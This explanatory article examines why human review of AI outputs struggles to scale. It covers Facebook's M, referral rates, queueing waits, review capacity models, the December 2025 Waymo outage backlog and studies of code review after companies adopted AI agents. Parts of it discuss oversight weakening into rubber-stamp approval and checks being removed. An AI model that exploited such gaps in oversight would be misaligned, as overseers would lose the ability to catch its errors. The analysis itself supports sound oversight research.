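# Why human review and correction of AI products is hard to scale

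## How people review and correct the output of AI products

In human review, people check what an AI model produces and then approve it, correct it, reject it or do the task themselves. Companies rely on it in customer support, insurance, fraud detection, software operations and other work where models still make costly mistakes. Every check takes a person's time. If a product's users double, the company can usually rent twice the computing power, but finding and training twice as many reviewers is slower and more expensive.

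In August 2015, Facebook announced M, an assistant inside its Messenger chat app that could book restaurants and flights, order flowers and, for a while, draw pictures on request. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, software drafted a reply to each message, and a contractor known as a "trainer" read the draft. If it made sense, the trainer sent it, which marked it as a good response. If it didn't, the trainer wrote a new reply, which gave the software an example of a better answer. Trainers also made phone calls and did research. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* quotes Alex Lebrun, who ran the AI team, as saying, "Everything the trainers do, we record every step."

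Facebook hoped that these records would let the software take over. David Marcus, the head of Messenger, said in November 2015 that one type of request might need 10,000, 50,000 or a million more examples before automation worked well, and that the company could then decide whether that type was worth pursuing. He cited flower orders as an example of progress. The software could now draft most of the exchange, with trainers still approving each message, whereas six weeks earlier it could not draft a good reply. Marcus said some cases would still need a person even if software came to handle most requests within a couple of years.

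Facebook's assistant M never grew beyond a test. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) and ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* both report about 2,000 users, while another count gives 10,000 by April 2017. By the usual estimate, software alone never handled more than 30% of requests. Marketing Dive, relaying a VentureBeat report, said that most requests needed a person. Facebook closed the service on 19 January 2018 and kept only M Suggestions, an automatic feature that proposed stickers or offered to share a location. The company said it had "learned a lot", according to CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018).

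Facebook did not say why it was closing M and would not tell The Register how many people had worked on it, so nobody outside the company can show that the cost of the trainers was the reason. Observers had expected that cost to be a problem from the start. Luckerson (2015), in *Here's how Facebook's new digital assistant works in the real world*, judged that Facebook could not extend human help to Messenger's 700 million users. A rough calculation supports this. Marcus's team had a few dozen trainers in late 2015. At three dozen for every 2,000 users, 700 million users would have needed 12.6 million trainers. The testers may well have used M far more than ordinary people would, but even a hundredth of that number is 126,000, and Facebook was then raising its number of content moderators from 3,500 to 7,500. The alternative was better software, but by April 2017 M's leader, Laurent Landowski,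 was unsure when that would come. "Sometimes we say this is three years, or five years," he told MIT Technology Review, in an article that Big Medium excerpts, and added that it might be ten or more.

### The three jobs of a review loop

M's trainers were part of a review loop, in which people check a model's outputs and approve, correct, reject or take over some of them. A review loop can stop bad outputs from reaching anyone, repair them, and produce corrections that the model can learn from.

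The jobs make different demands. To stop a bad answer, a reviewer only has to recognise it. To repair it, the reviewer has to know or find the right answer, which can take as long as doing the task from scratch. Both are running costs that return with every new batch of outputs. Corrections for training are closer to an investment, and they pay off only if the model learns enough from them to need fewer corrections later. (They have a second use as test cases. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, recommends feeding what reviewers find back into the data on which the company evaluates its system.)

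M combined software with paid workers and used their work as training data, an investment that has turned out better elsewhere. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), a scholarly book, discusses M alongside Calendar help, a Microsoft assistant for scheduling meetings that took the same approach. According to the book, Calendar help's technology has since grown well beyond that mixed design and influenced a later Microsoft product, Scheduler. Scheduling is a much narrower job than doing whatever a Messenger user might ask for, which probably explains much of the difference, though two cases cannot settle it.

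### When the check happens

Much of the literature classifies human involvement by the person's role in decisions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in to handle exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Usage varies, and the exact definitions matter to lawyers in particular. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which deals with the European Union's AI Act, reserves the term "human oversight" for people who can intervene but are not needed for every decision. To work out how many reviewers are needed, it is simpler to classify checks by when they take place and how many outputs they cover.

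Under approval before release, a person must agree to each output before it goes out. M worked this way, according to Marcus's 2015 account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions of this approach in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools). In one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, the agent hands control back so that a person can change the details or add missing context before the action is taken. Approval gives a reviewer the best chance of preventing harm, but the work grows in proportion to the product's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers it inherently impossible to approve each action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task.

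Some products send only the hard cases to people. MIT Technology Review's account of M in 2017 fits this pattern better than Marcus's does. In it, algorithms tried to work out the request, and a person invisibly took over when they failed. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) gives present-day examples: support chatbots pass on requests they cannot resolve, IT helpdesks send complex tickets to technicians, and fraud systems clear routine payments and forward doubtful ones to analysts. Many products refer a case when its confidence score falls below a threshold. Referring only hard cases can save a great deal of labour, but reviewers never see the wrong answers that score above the threshold.

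Some checks happen after people have already received the output. In the setting described in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the records of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. The student has already read the answer, so the tutor can correct the system or follow up with the student but cannot stop the mistake from reaching them. These later checks work well for measuring error rates, because a random sample of a few hundred outputs gives about as good an estimate for a large product as for a small one. This work therefore need not grow with usage. *AI Assurance* recommends taking such samples regardless of the automated scores, to catch kinds of failure that the automated tests do not yet cover.

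### Who does the checking

M's trainers worked for the vendor, the company that made the product. So did the workers behind Just Walk Out, Amazon's technology for shops without checkouts. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* cites Just Walk Out as a case of hidden human labour. A vendor that employs the reviewers sees their cost in its own accounts and will notice if it rises as fast as revenue.

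Often the customer's staff review the output instead of the vendor's. For example, a hospital buys or builds an agent that prepares insurance approvals, and its nurses check the results. A software company lets an agent diagnose outages, and its engineers decide whether to act on the diagnosis. The vendor can then add customers without hiring reviewers, since each customer supplies its own. The review still takes staff time, but the customer pays for it, and the hours are mixed in with the staff's other duties.

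The reviewer may also be the end user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for the user's permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the interruption rate counts only problems that users noticed.

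### How common review loops are

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Two widely cited findings are that 68% of these agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes and that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

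Every survey question was optional, so the first number is based on 60 answers and the second on 31, which makes the 74% about 23 systems. Respondents could select several evaluation methods, so 74% is the share that use any human evaluation. It covers checks during development as well as checks on live output. The next most common method, at 52%, was to have another AI model judge the output. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and, among the interviewed teams, towards the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence, and agents have become much more capable since 2025.

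In some of the interviewed teams, the agent suggests an action and an expert approves it. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and low-scoring cases went to experts, who also saw a random sample of the high-scoring ones. One product therefore often uses both referral and checks afterwards.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions by agents that customers had built on its models), 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls and did not have access to any review that took place outside the recorded exchange.

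### A worked example

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many of its product's answers people check. For example, if a product gives 10,000 answers a day and a proper check takes 3 minutes, checking every answer takes 500 hours a day. If each reviewer has 6 working hours a day for checking, the company needs 84 reviewers. If the product refers only 5% of its answers to people, checking those 500 answers takes 25 hours, and 5 reviewers are enough.

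*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives symbols for most of these quantities. The paper is about institutions, such as patent offices and courts, that face large numbers of AI-written submissions.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (V) | outputs that call for review in a period | 10,000 a day under full review, 500 at a 5% referral rate |
| Time per item (L) | reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth | 3 minutes |
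| Review capacity (C) | reviewer time available in the same period | 360 minutes a day for each reviewer |
| Referral rate | share of outputs sent to a person | 100% or 5% |
| Error rate (p) | share of outputs that are wrong before any review | 2%, assumed here |
| Detection rate (d) | share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 80%, assumed here |

Naito's condition for real review is that the review load, which is volume multiplied by time per item, stays within capacity (V × L ≤ C). He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated on real institutions. The condition depends heavily on measuring the time per item "at the required depth". If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each answer, 14 of them could get through all 10,000, but the check would be different and weaker. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, similarly distinguishes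 ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning.

The error rate and the detection rate determine how many wrong answers reach users. With an error rate of 2%, 200 of the day's answers are wrong. Under full review at a detection rate of 80%, reviewers catch 160 of them (V × p × d) and the other 40 reach users (V × p × (1 − d)). The company sees only the 160 that were caught, so it cannot tell whether its reviewers caught 160 errors out of 200 or out of 400.

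Reviewers can catch only the errors that are referred to them. Suppose referral works fairly well, and the 500 referred answers include 120 of the 200 wrong ones. If reviewers still catch 80% of the wrong answers they see, they catch 96, and users receive the other 104. The company has cut its reviewers from 84 to 5, but more than twice as many errors reach users as before.

If usage grows tenfold, to 100,000 answers a day, and the product still refers 5% of them, the company needs 42 reviewers. If the product has improved enough to refer only 0.5%, the original 5 reviewers are still enough. Whether the referral rate can fall that far depends on why the product needs people. Some needs for correction come from closable gaps, which shrink with more data, better models or more engineering, as M's trouble with flower orders seems to have begun to do. Others come from inherent gaps, which remain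 whatever the company adds, because their cause lies in the kind of model, the request or the user.

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, seven relied on expert review because they were still building their automated tests. That need should be temporary. Five reported that errors increased as tasks became more complex, which often led them to bring in a person. Better models may reduce that need, but it can return each time a company gives its agent harder work.

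## When review work outgrows the reviewers

People often argue that human review of AI products must fail as the products grow. The argument has three premises: more use creates more review work, use grows faster than the supply of reviewers, and neither the time per item nor the share of items referred to reviewers falls fast enough to compensate. If all three are true, there will eventually be more work than reviewers can handle. After that, some outputs go unchecked, or everything waits longer, or reviewers hurry and catch fewer errors.

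*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate at which AI agents generate decisions that need approval (G) with the rate at which a person can properly verify them (H). Review stays substantive while G is no larger than H. When G is far larger, people keep approving decisions, but they rely on proxy signals and no longer understand what they approve. The condition G ≤ H is equivalent to Naito's (V × L ≤ C), since H is capacity divided by time per item.

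In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the same idea to a whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result hardly falls because it depends on human time. They call the present human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable". Both papers are theoretical, so how well their conclusions apply to a given product depends largely on whether their premises are true of it.

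### Whether more use means more review

Review work grows in proportion to use when reviewers must approve every output or the product refers a fixed share to them, but not when they check random samples to measure the error rate.

Whether review work outgrows the reviewers also depends on who reviews. If end users check the output themselves, every new user is also a new reviewer, so a product can grow from a thousand users to a billion without a shortage of reviewers. A shortage appears when each user receives more output than they can check. A programmer who can follow one agent's work may be unable to follow ten agents at once, and the vendor's growth figures will not show this problem.

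Catalini and colleagues explain which AI products spread first by how much effort it takes to check their output. The early products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person could verify in seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become the scarce resource as agents take on longer and riskier tasks, which take much longer to check. This is plausible, although early models were also better at short outputs, which would have produced the same pattern.

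### Whether use grows faster than the supply of reviewers

The best evidence that the volume of submissions can jump comes from institutions that must read whatever people send them. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. He also cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

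The preprint figures describe a one-time rise for each author who adopts the tools, not an annual growth rate. Naito estimates that if adoption takes a few years, total volume might grow by 10% to 27% a year during that time, which he calls plausible but not established. The patent figure isn't an annual growth rate either, and it is weaker evidence because it covers only a single month of filings.

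Naito also assumes that reviewer numbers grow slowly, with hiring adding at most a constant number each year. That seems reasonable for a patent office with a fixed budget and a long training period. It is less convincing for a company whose revenue rises with use, because it can hire in proportion.

### Whether each use needs less review over time

Reviewers can keep up with growing use if the referral rate falls quickly enough. If their capacity and the time per item stay constant, 30% yearly growth in use requires the referral rate to fall by 23% a year. If use doubles every year, the referral rate has to halve every year, which would take it from 5% to about 0.16% in five years.

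Outsiders can rarely check whether review work is outgrowing the reviewers. Makers of driverless cars, for example, employ remote staff who give a car guidance when its software can't determine what to do. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

One of the seven, Motional, did give a related number in its reply, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published with the other letters. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. The share is now about 6%, after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding things. If all other requests had stayed equally common per mile, total requests per mile would have fallen by about 89%. But Motional reported only shares, and the same two percentages could arise if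 other requests had multiplied, so they are weak evidence about the total.

The review time per item could rise or fall. Naito divides it into identifying what kind of statement the item is, judging it, and acting on the judgment, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. He argues that better models mostly reduce the time spent judging, partly because reviewers who rarely see errors check less. The work of acting on judgments grows with the number of outputs the institution accepts, however accurate they are. He also suspects that uncertainty about where a text came from makes it slower to identify the kind of statement, but nobody has measured the effect.

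### How long spare capacity lasts

Naito's main result concerns an institution that starts with more reviewer time than it needs. Let W₀ be the review load today and g its yearly growth rate, so that the load after t years is W₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Let C₀ be today's capacity, and suppose that hiring adds a fixed fraction a of that original amount each year, which gives C₀(1 + at). The starting slack, s, is C₀ divided by W₀. Load reaches capacity when

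(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + at). Over time, the left side rises in a straight line, while the right side follows a curve that keeps flattening. The line starts below the curve, because s is greater than 1, but it must eventually cross the curve, and it does so exactly once. Load therefore eventually exceeds capacity for any positive growth rate, any initial slack and any steady pace of hiring.

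Without hiring, the formula reduces to t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g). At 30% growth, doubling capacity adds ln(2) / ln(1.3), or 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in load adds ln(20) / ln(1.3), or 11.4 years. A company achieves that cut if it stops checking every answer and refers only 5% of them to reviewers, provided that each check takes as long as before.

Lowering the growth rate instead stretches all the remaining time. The table applies the formula to two institutions that do no hiring, one starting with twice the reviewer time it needs and the other with ten times.

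| Change made today | Years until overload, starting with 2 times the time needed | Years until overload, starting with 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| None (load grows 30% a year) | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Double the capacity | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Cut the load by 95%, permanently | 14.1 | 20.2 |
| Lower growth to 15% a year | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Lower growth to 5% a year | 14.2 | 47.2 |
| Lower growth to zero | never | never |

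Halving the growth rate gives the institution with plenty of slack 7.7 more years, about three times the gain from doubling capacity. The institution that is already half full gains slightly less from halving growth than from doubling capacity. So the advice to reduce the growth rate is strongest for institutions that act early or can bring growth close to zero.

A referral rate that keeps falling slows the growth of the review load. If use grows by 30% a year and the referral rate falls by 20% a year, the load grows by only 4% a year (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). A single large improvement with no further gains helps much less in the long run, so it matters whether a product keeps learning from corrections. Naito wants institutions to limit the inflow, for example by capping how much each person may submit.

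Hiring helps more than the table suggests, though it only delays the shortage unless staff grows fast enough. If the institution with twice the reviewer time it needs adds 15% of its original staff each year, it runs out of reviewer time after 4.7 years instead of 2.6. If its staff instead grows by a compound 20% a year, it runs out after 8.7 years, and at 30% it never does. Naito also proves that when capacity compounds, load overtakes it only if load grows faster.

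His argument applies where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, a human reviewer or the deploying organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone may submit work. Patent examination and academic peer review meet all four conditions. A hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis does not, because it controls its caseload, which determines the volume of work. Many companies are more like the hospital than the patent office, because they can raise prices, set usage limits or put new customers on a waiting list.

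Naito also simulated this model, which is uncalibrated. In the median case, an institution that relies on hiring and training alone is overloaded by year 5. Those runs assume that the time per item grows by 10% to 40% a year, and he says there is no direct evidence for this. Even if it doesn't grow, the load exceeds capacity within 30 years in 94.5% of runs.

No product keeps growing at a compound rate forever. At 30% a year, use grows twentyfold in 11.4 years, and many products will have run out of new customers before then. For those products, a permanent 95% cut in review work per use may be enough.

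### Why reviewers need idle time

V × L ≤ C compares totals over a period, so it holds even when the work would fill every minute of the reviewers' day. In practice, reviewers with that much work would have an enormous backlog, because work arrives irregularly and they cannot save idle time at ten o'clock for a rush at eleven.

In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer takes items in order of arrival. Items arrive independently at random times, and the length of a check also varies at random. Let ρ be utilisation, the share of time the reviewer is busy. The chance that exactly n items are present, including the one under review, is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, so the average number present is ρ/(1 − ρ). A new item waits for all of these, so its mean wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a check.

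When a reviewer is busy 50% of the time, the mean wait is the length of one check. At 80% it is 4 checks, and at 95% it is 19. If each check takes three minutes, the mean wait rises from 12 minutes at 80% to 57 minutes at 95%, although the reviewer is doing only about a fifth more work. At 99% it is almost five hours, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

Large teams keep waits much shorter. Under the same assumptions, when ten reviewers share one line at 95% utilisation, the average wait is about 1.7 times the length of a check, or 5 minutes, because one reviewer's busy spell tends to coincide with another's quiet one. In this respect review gets easier as a product grows, which critics of human review seldom mention. A company with many customers can keep its reviewers busier than a small one can and still answer quickly.

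Delays in review matter more for some products than others. A patent application can wait weeks without becoming more dangerous, but a self-driving car that has stopped at a junction because it needs human guidance blocks traffic until someone responds.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how many remote helpers a fleet of driverless cars would need. They concluded that a shared pool of helpers was already far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. They also found that service performance changes markedly when requests arrive in batches. In their main example, one car's request produces a set of simulated situations for several people to judge at once. Anything that made many cars ask for help at the same moment would have a similar effect. A large pool is efficient because some cars' busy spells offset other cars' quiet ones, which stops happening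 when all the cars need help together.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and would wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks out of caution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

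Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were dark from noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests from the cars rose far above normal, and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

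Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve the car manually. Waymo points out that some stops happened away from dark signals, because of heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour. Some cars stopped more than once, so accounts that describe more than 1,500 stalled cars overstate the number.

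SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. The head of the emergency department told a hearing that city staff called the line 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

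The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo has not published the number of requests, but a rough calculation shows that the daily total explains little. If 7,000 crossings had each needed a one-minute check, spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, about 19 agents would have been busy at any time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number on duty worldwide at about 70, as of two months later. Those agents also serve other cities, but on average the system would have had spare capacity.

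If all 829 cars had asked at once, 70 agents with nothing else to do would have needed 12 minutes to answer them all, at a minute each, and a car that got through could meet another dark signal a few streets on. Waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which probably led to further stops and requests. The real sequence of events lay somewhere between these two extremes. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog.

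Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, who said the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the driving, but the cars were designed to request confirmation at dark signals, and the burden this created depended on how many cars might send requests at once. When the fleet was small, a citywide outage would have produced a manageable number of requests. Waymo kept the rule as the fleet grew, and said after the event that it was refining the checks to match its current scale.

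More agents would have shortened the waits, and city supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to expand its staff. The changes Waymo has described in most detail instead reduce requests to them. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals sets off an internal alert. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that in a regionwide outage, cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

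This is a sensible response if the confirmations were nearly always a formality. But if agents sometimes correctly told a car to wait, the change removes a protection just when many cars face unusual conditions. Waymo has not said how often agents refused to confirm.

A person in every driver's seat would have prevented the backlog, since each car would have had its own helper, but remote assistance replaces that expensive arrangement. A company that shares reviewers among many users saves money on ordinary days, and it has to decide how much of the savings to spend on preparing for the rare days when everyone calls for help at once.

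### What a check costs

If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and makes 20 checks an hour, each check costs $1.50. Sending 5% of the product's answers to a reviewer then adds 7.5 cents to the average cost of an answer, while checking every answer adds $1.50.

These amounts do not change with the number of answers. A company whose use grows tenfold pays ten times as much for review, and if it charges by use, it also earns ten times as much. The costs of restaurants and taxi firms also rise in proportion to use, and many of these businesses have grown large. People who object that human review "does not scale" often mean only that its cost rises in this way, which is sustainable if the revenue from each use covers its review and the company can find the reviewers.

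Waymo has 70 remote agents on duty at all times, or 11,760 hours a week, and provides more than 400,000 rides a week. That is at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. At the assumed $30 an hour, this would cost about 88 cents per ride, though the true figure is probably lower because about half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas. A taxi fare can easily cover that, but a free chatbot service could not cover 88 cents for every conversation.

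Under a flat subscription, reviewing a heavy user's answers can cost more than the user pays. At 7.5 cents an answer, review costs $3.75 a month for a $20 subscriber who asks 50 questions and $22.50 for one who asks 300. Idle time also raises the cost. If reviewers are busy only 80% of the time, so that nobody waits long, a check costs $1.88, or 9.4 cents averaged over all answers. Keeping enough spare staff for an event like the San Francisco outage would cost a good deal more.

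Investors have noticed the effect on profits. Casado and Bornstein (2020), in *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that AI companies often had gross margins of 50% to 60%, while comparable software companies had 60% to 80% or more and service businesses had 30% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product.

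Casado and Bornstein gave two main reasons why AI companies were less profitable than software firms, the cost of cloud computing and the cost of people. Many AI companies spent 25% or more of their revenue on cloud resources. Many also spent up to 10–15% on cleaning and labelling training data, and some also paid people to step in while the product was running. Casado and Bornstein expected the need for such people to decline as models improved but thought it unlikely to disappear. Their figures came from interviews with several founders, so they reflect what one investor saw in 2020, not a survey of the industry. Even on those figures, the companies kept at least half of their revenue after direct costs, so human support reduced their profitability without making the businesses unworkable.

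Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has since become more relaxed about margins. In a post written shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, it argues that low gross margins at one moment do not show that a business is unsustainable. Companies can limit their heaviest users, charge by use or send easy queries to cheaper models. By some benchmarks, the cost of running a model of a given quality had also fallen between tenfold and more than a hundredfold in 18 months. The firm invests in such companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its points about pricing are sound and apply equally to products with human reviewers.

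The post's point about falling costs applies to computing, not to human review, which the post does not discuss. An hour of a reviewer's time has not become a hundred times cheaper, and if everything else in a product does, review will make up a growing share of the remaining cost. A company can refer fewer outputs to reviewers, make checks quicker, or accept the cost, as a taxi company accepts its drivers' wages.

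The remaining limit is the supply of reviewers. Motional trains its remote agents for about 60 days, so it could not expand its team in an evening, but it could double the team within a year if it had the money. Money helps less when only experienced specialists can check the work, because higher pay mostly moves existing specialists between employers, and new ones take years to train.

Catalini and colleagues think AI could even shrink this supply. People become experts partly by doing routine work when they are young, and companies are now automating that work. The paper's term for this is the "Missing Junior Loop". Experienced professionals also have reason to turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. Catalini and colleagues predict both effects from a model rather than measuring them. If the predictions are right, companies in those fields could have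 the money to pay for review but too few people qualified to do it.

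## What happened to code review when AI began writing the code

Software companies have the best records of what happens when output grows faster than the supply of people to check it. To change a shared program, a programmer usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague checks before it becomes part of the program. Platforms such as GitHub record when each pull request arrived, who commented on it, how long it waited and who approved it. The numbers are also very large. GitHub reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, as Treude and Baltes (2026) note in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

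### Longer queues at 655 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied hundreds of companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. The companies adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the changes at each company after adoption with changes over the same months at companies that had not yet adopted the agents. This comparison removes the effect of any trend that all the companies shared, but not of other changes that happened at the same time as adoption, such as an ambitious new project that led a company to buy the agents.

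Chen and Stratton's paper, in its version of 4 August 2026, used data up to March from 718 companies and found that agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August, covering 655 companies and 720,542 engineers. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the new estimates.

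| Outcome | Change after a company adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

An issue is a task in a company's tracking system, such as a bug to fix or a feature to build, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the August version allowed for. It may have risen because the agents improved, because the companies learned to use them, or because the set of companies was different.

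Pull request volume rose by 35.7% and the labour companies put into review rose by 43.4%, so each pull request took about 6% more review labour (1.434 / 1.357). Yet pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to pick them up. In the simplest queueing model, with reviews of constant average length, an increase from 80% to 86.5% in the share of time reviewers are busy is enough to lengthen the mean wait by 60%. The model describes code review only loosely, because engineers fit reviews around their own work, but it suggests that the companies may have been only slightly short of reviewing time.

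Hiring would not have fixed this quickly, because new employees don't know the code, and in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code being reviewed. Woodruff concludes that a company's review capacity depends on how many of its people understand each part of its software.

Two days before his summary, Woodruff had published an essay saying that most overloaded teams approve changes without really reading them. He withdrew that claim after reading the paper. He now thinks the gap between pull requests and finished work comes from reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back. The August version partly supports him, since it found that a larger share of changes needed revision after companies adopted agents. But engineers may also be splitting work into more pull requests, or submitting changes not tied to any issue. Chen and Stratton did check whether the issues had become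 bigger, by predicting how long each would take an engineer to resolve, and found no sign of it.

The result on bugs is the most encouraging for human review, but Woodruff cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages. Chen and Stratton interviewed one engineer who described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company required senior approval for all AI-generated code.

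Chen and Stratton also simulated software output to 2031. If review stays as slow as it is now, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Forecasts this far ahead depend heavily on the model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the size of the gap gives managers a strong reason to make review faster. As Woodruff points out, they can do that with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving more changes automatically, and the figures for time to approval will look equally good either way.

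### How 180% more commits became 30% more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They measured the effect of adoption at several stages, from lines of code through commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests to releases (packaged, numbered versions of a program).

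In the paper's 27 May 2026 version, developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Some accounts of the paper instead give the correct figures for interactive agents alone, which are 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and combining that with the 20% from interactive agents gives 32% (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). The 30% figure for releases therefore appears to include no contribution from autonomous agents, while the 180% figure for commits does include one, so the drop from commits to releases looks somewhat steeper than it should.

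To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain in which people add effort at each stage to what the previous stage produced. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. It ranges from zero, where the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies, to very high values, where one can almost replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort of reviewing and releasing it.

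A single stage shows what this implies. Let X be the code that reaches the stage and H the human effort there, and set both to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With ten times as much code, it rises by 26%, and beyond that, more code adds practically nothing. If human effort doubles along with the code, output doubles. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the code alone would raise output by 41%, and adding more code could raise output without limit.

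The ceiling holds only while the later stages need people. Demirer and colleagues say that future models could raise it by writing code that needs less review or by doing more of the later work themselves.

The estimate of 0.25 is limited evidence about review because Demirer and colleagues obtained it by fitting their model to the shrinking effects, so anything else that made the effects shrink would also have produced a low elasticity. With all three kinds of tool, lines of code rose about 17-fold but commits only 2.8-fold, and that gap arises before a colleague has seen any pull request. Pull requests rose 2.5-fold, almost as much as commits. Teams can also put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates what they shipped.

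Some of the extra software may also have little value. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new applications across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in application use in the first three months after launch. Faster review would not have changed that. Chen and Stratton's study is better evidence that review is a bottleneck, because it measures the wait for review directly.

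### Whether AI reviewers help people keep up

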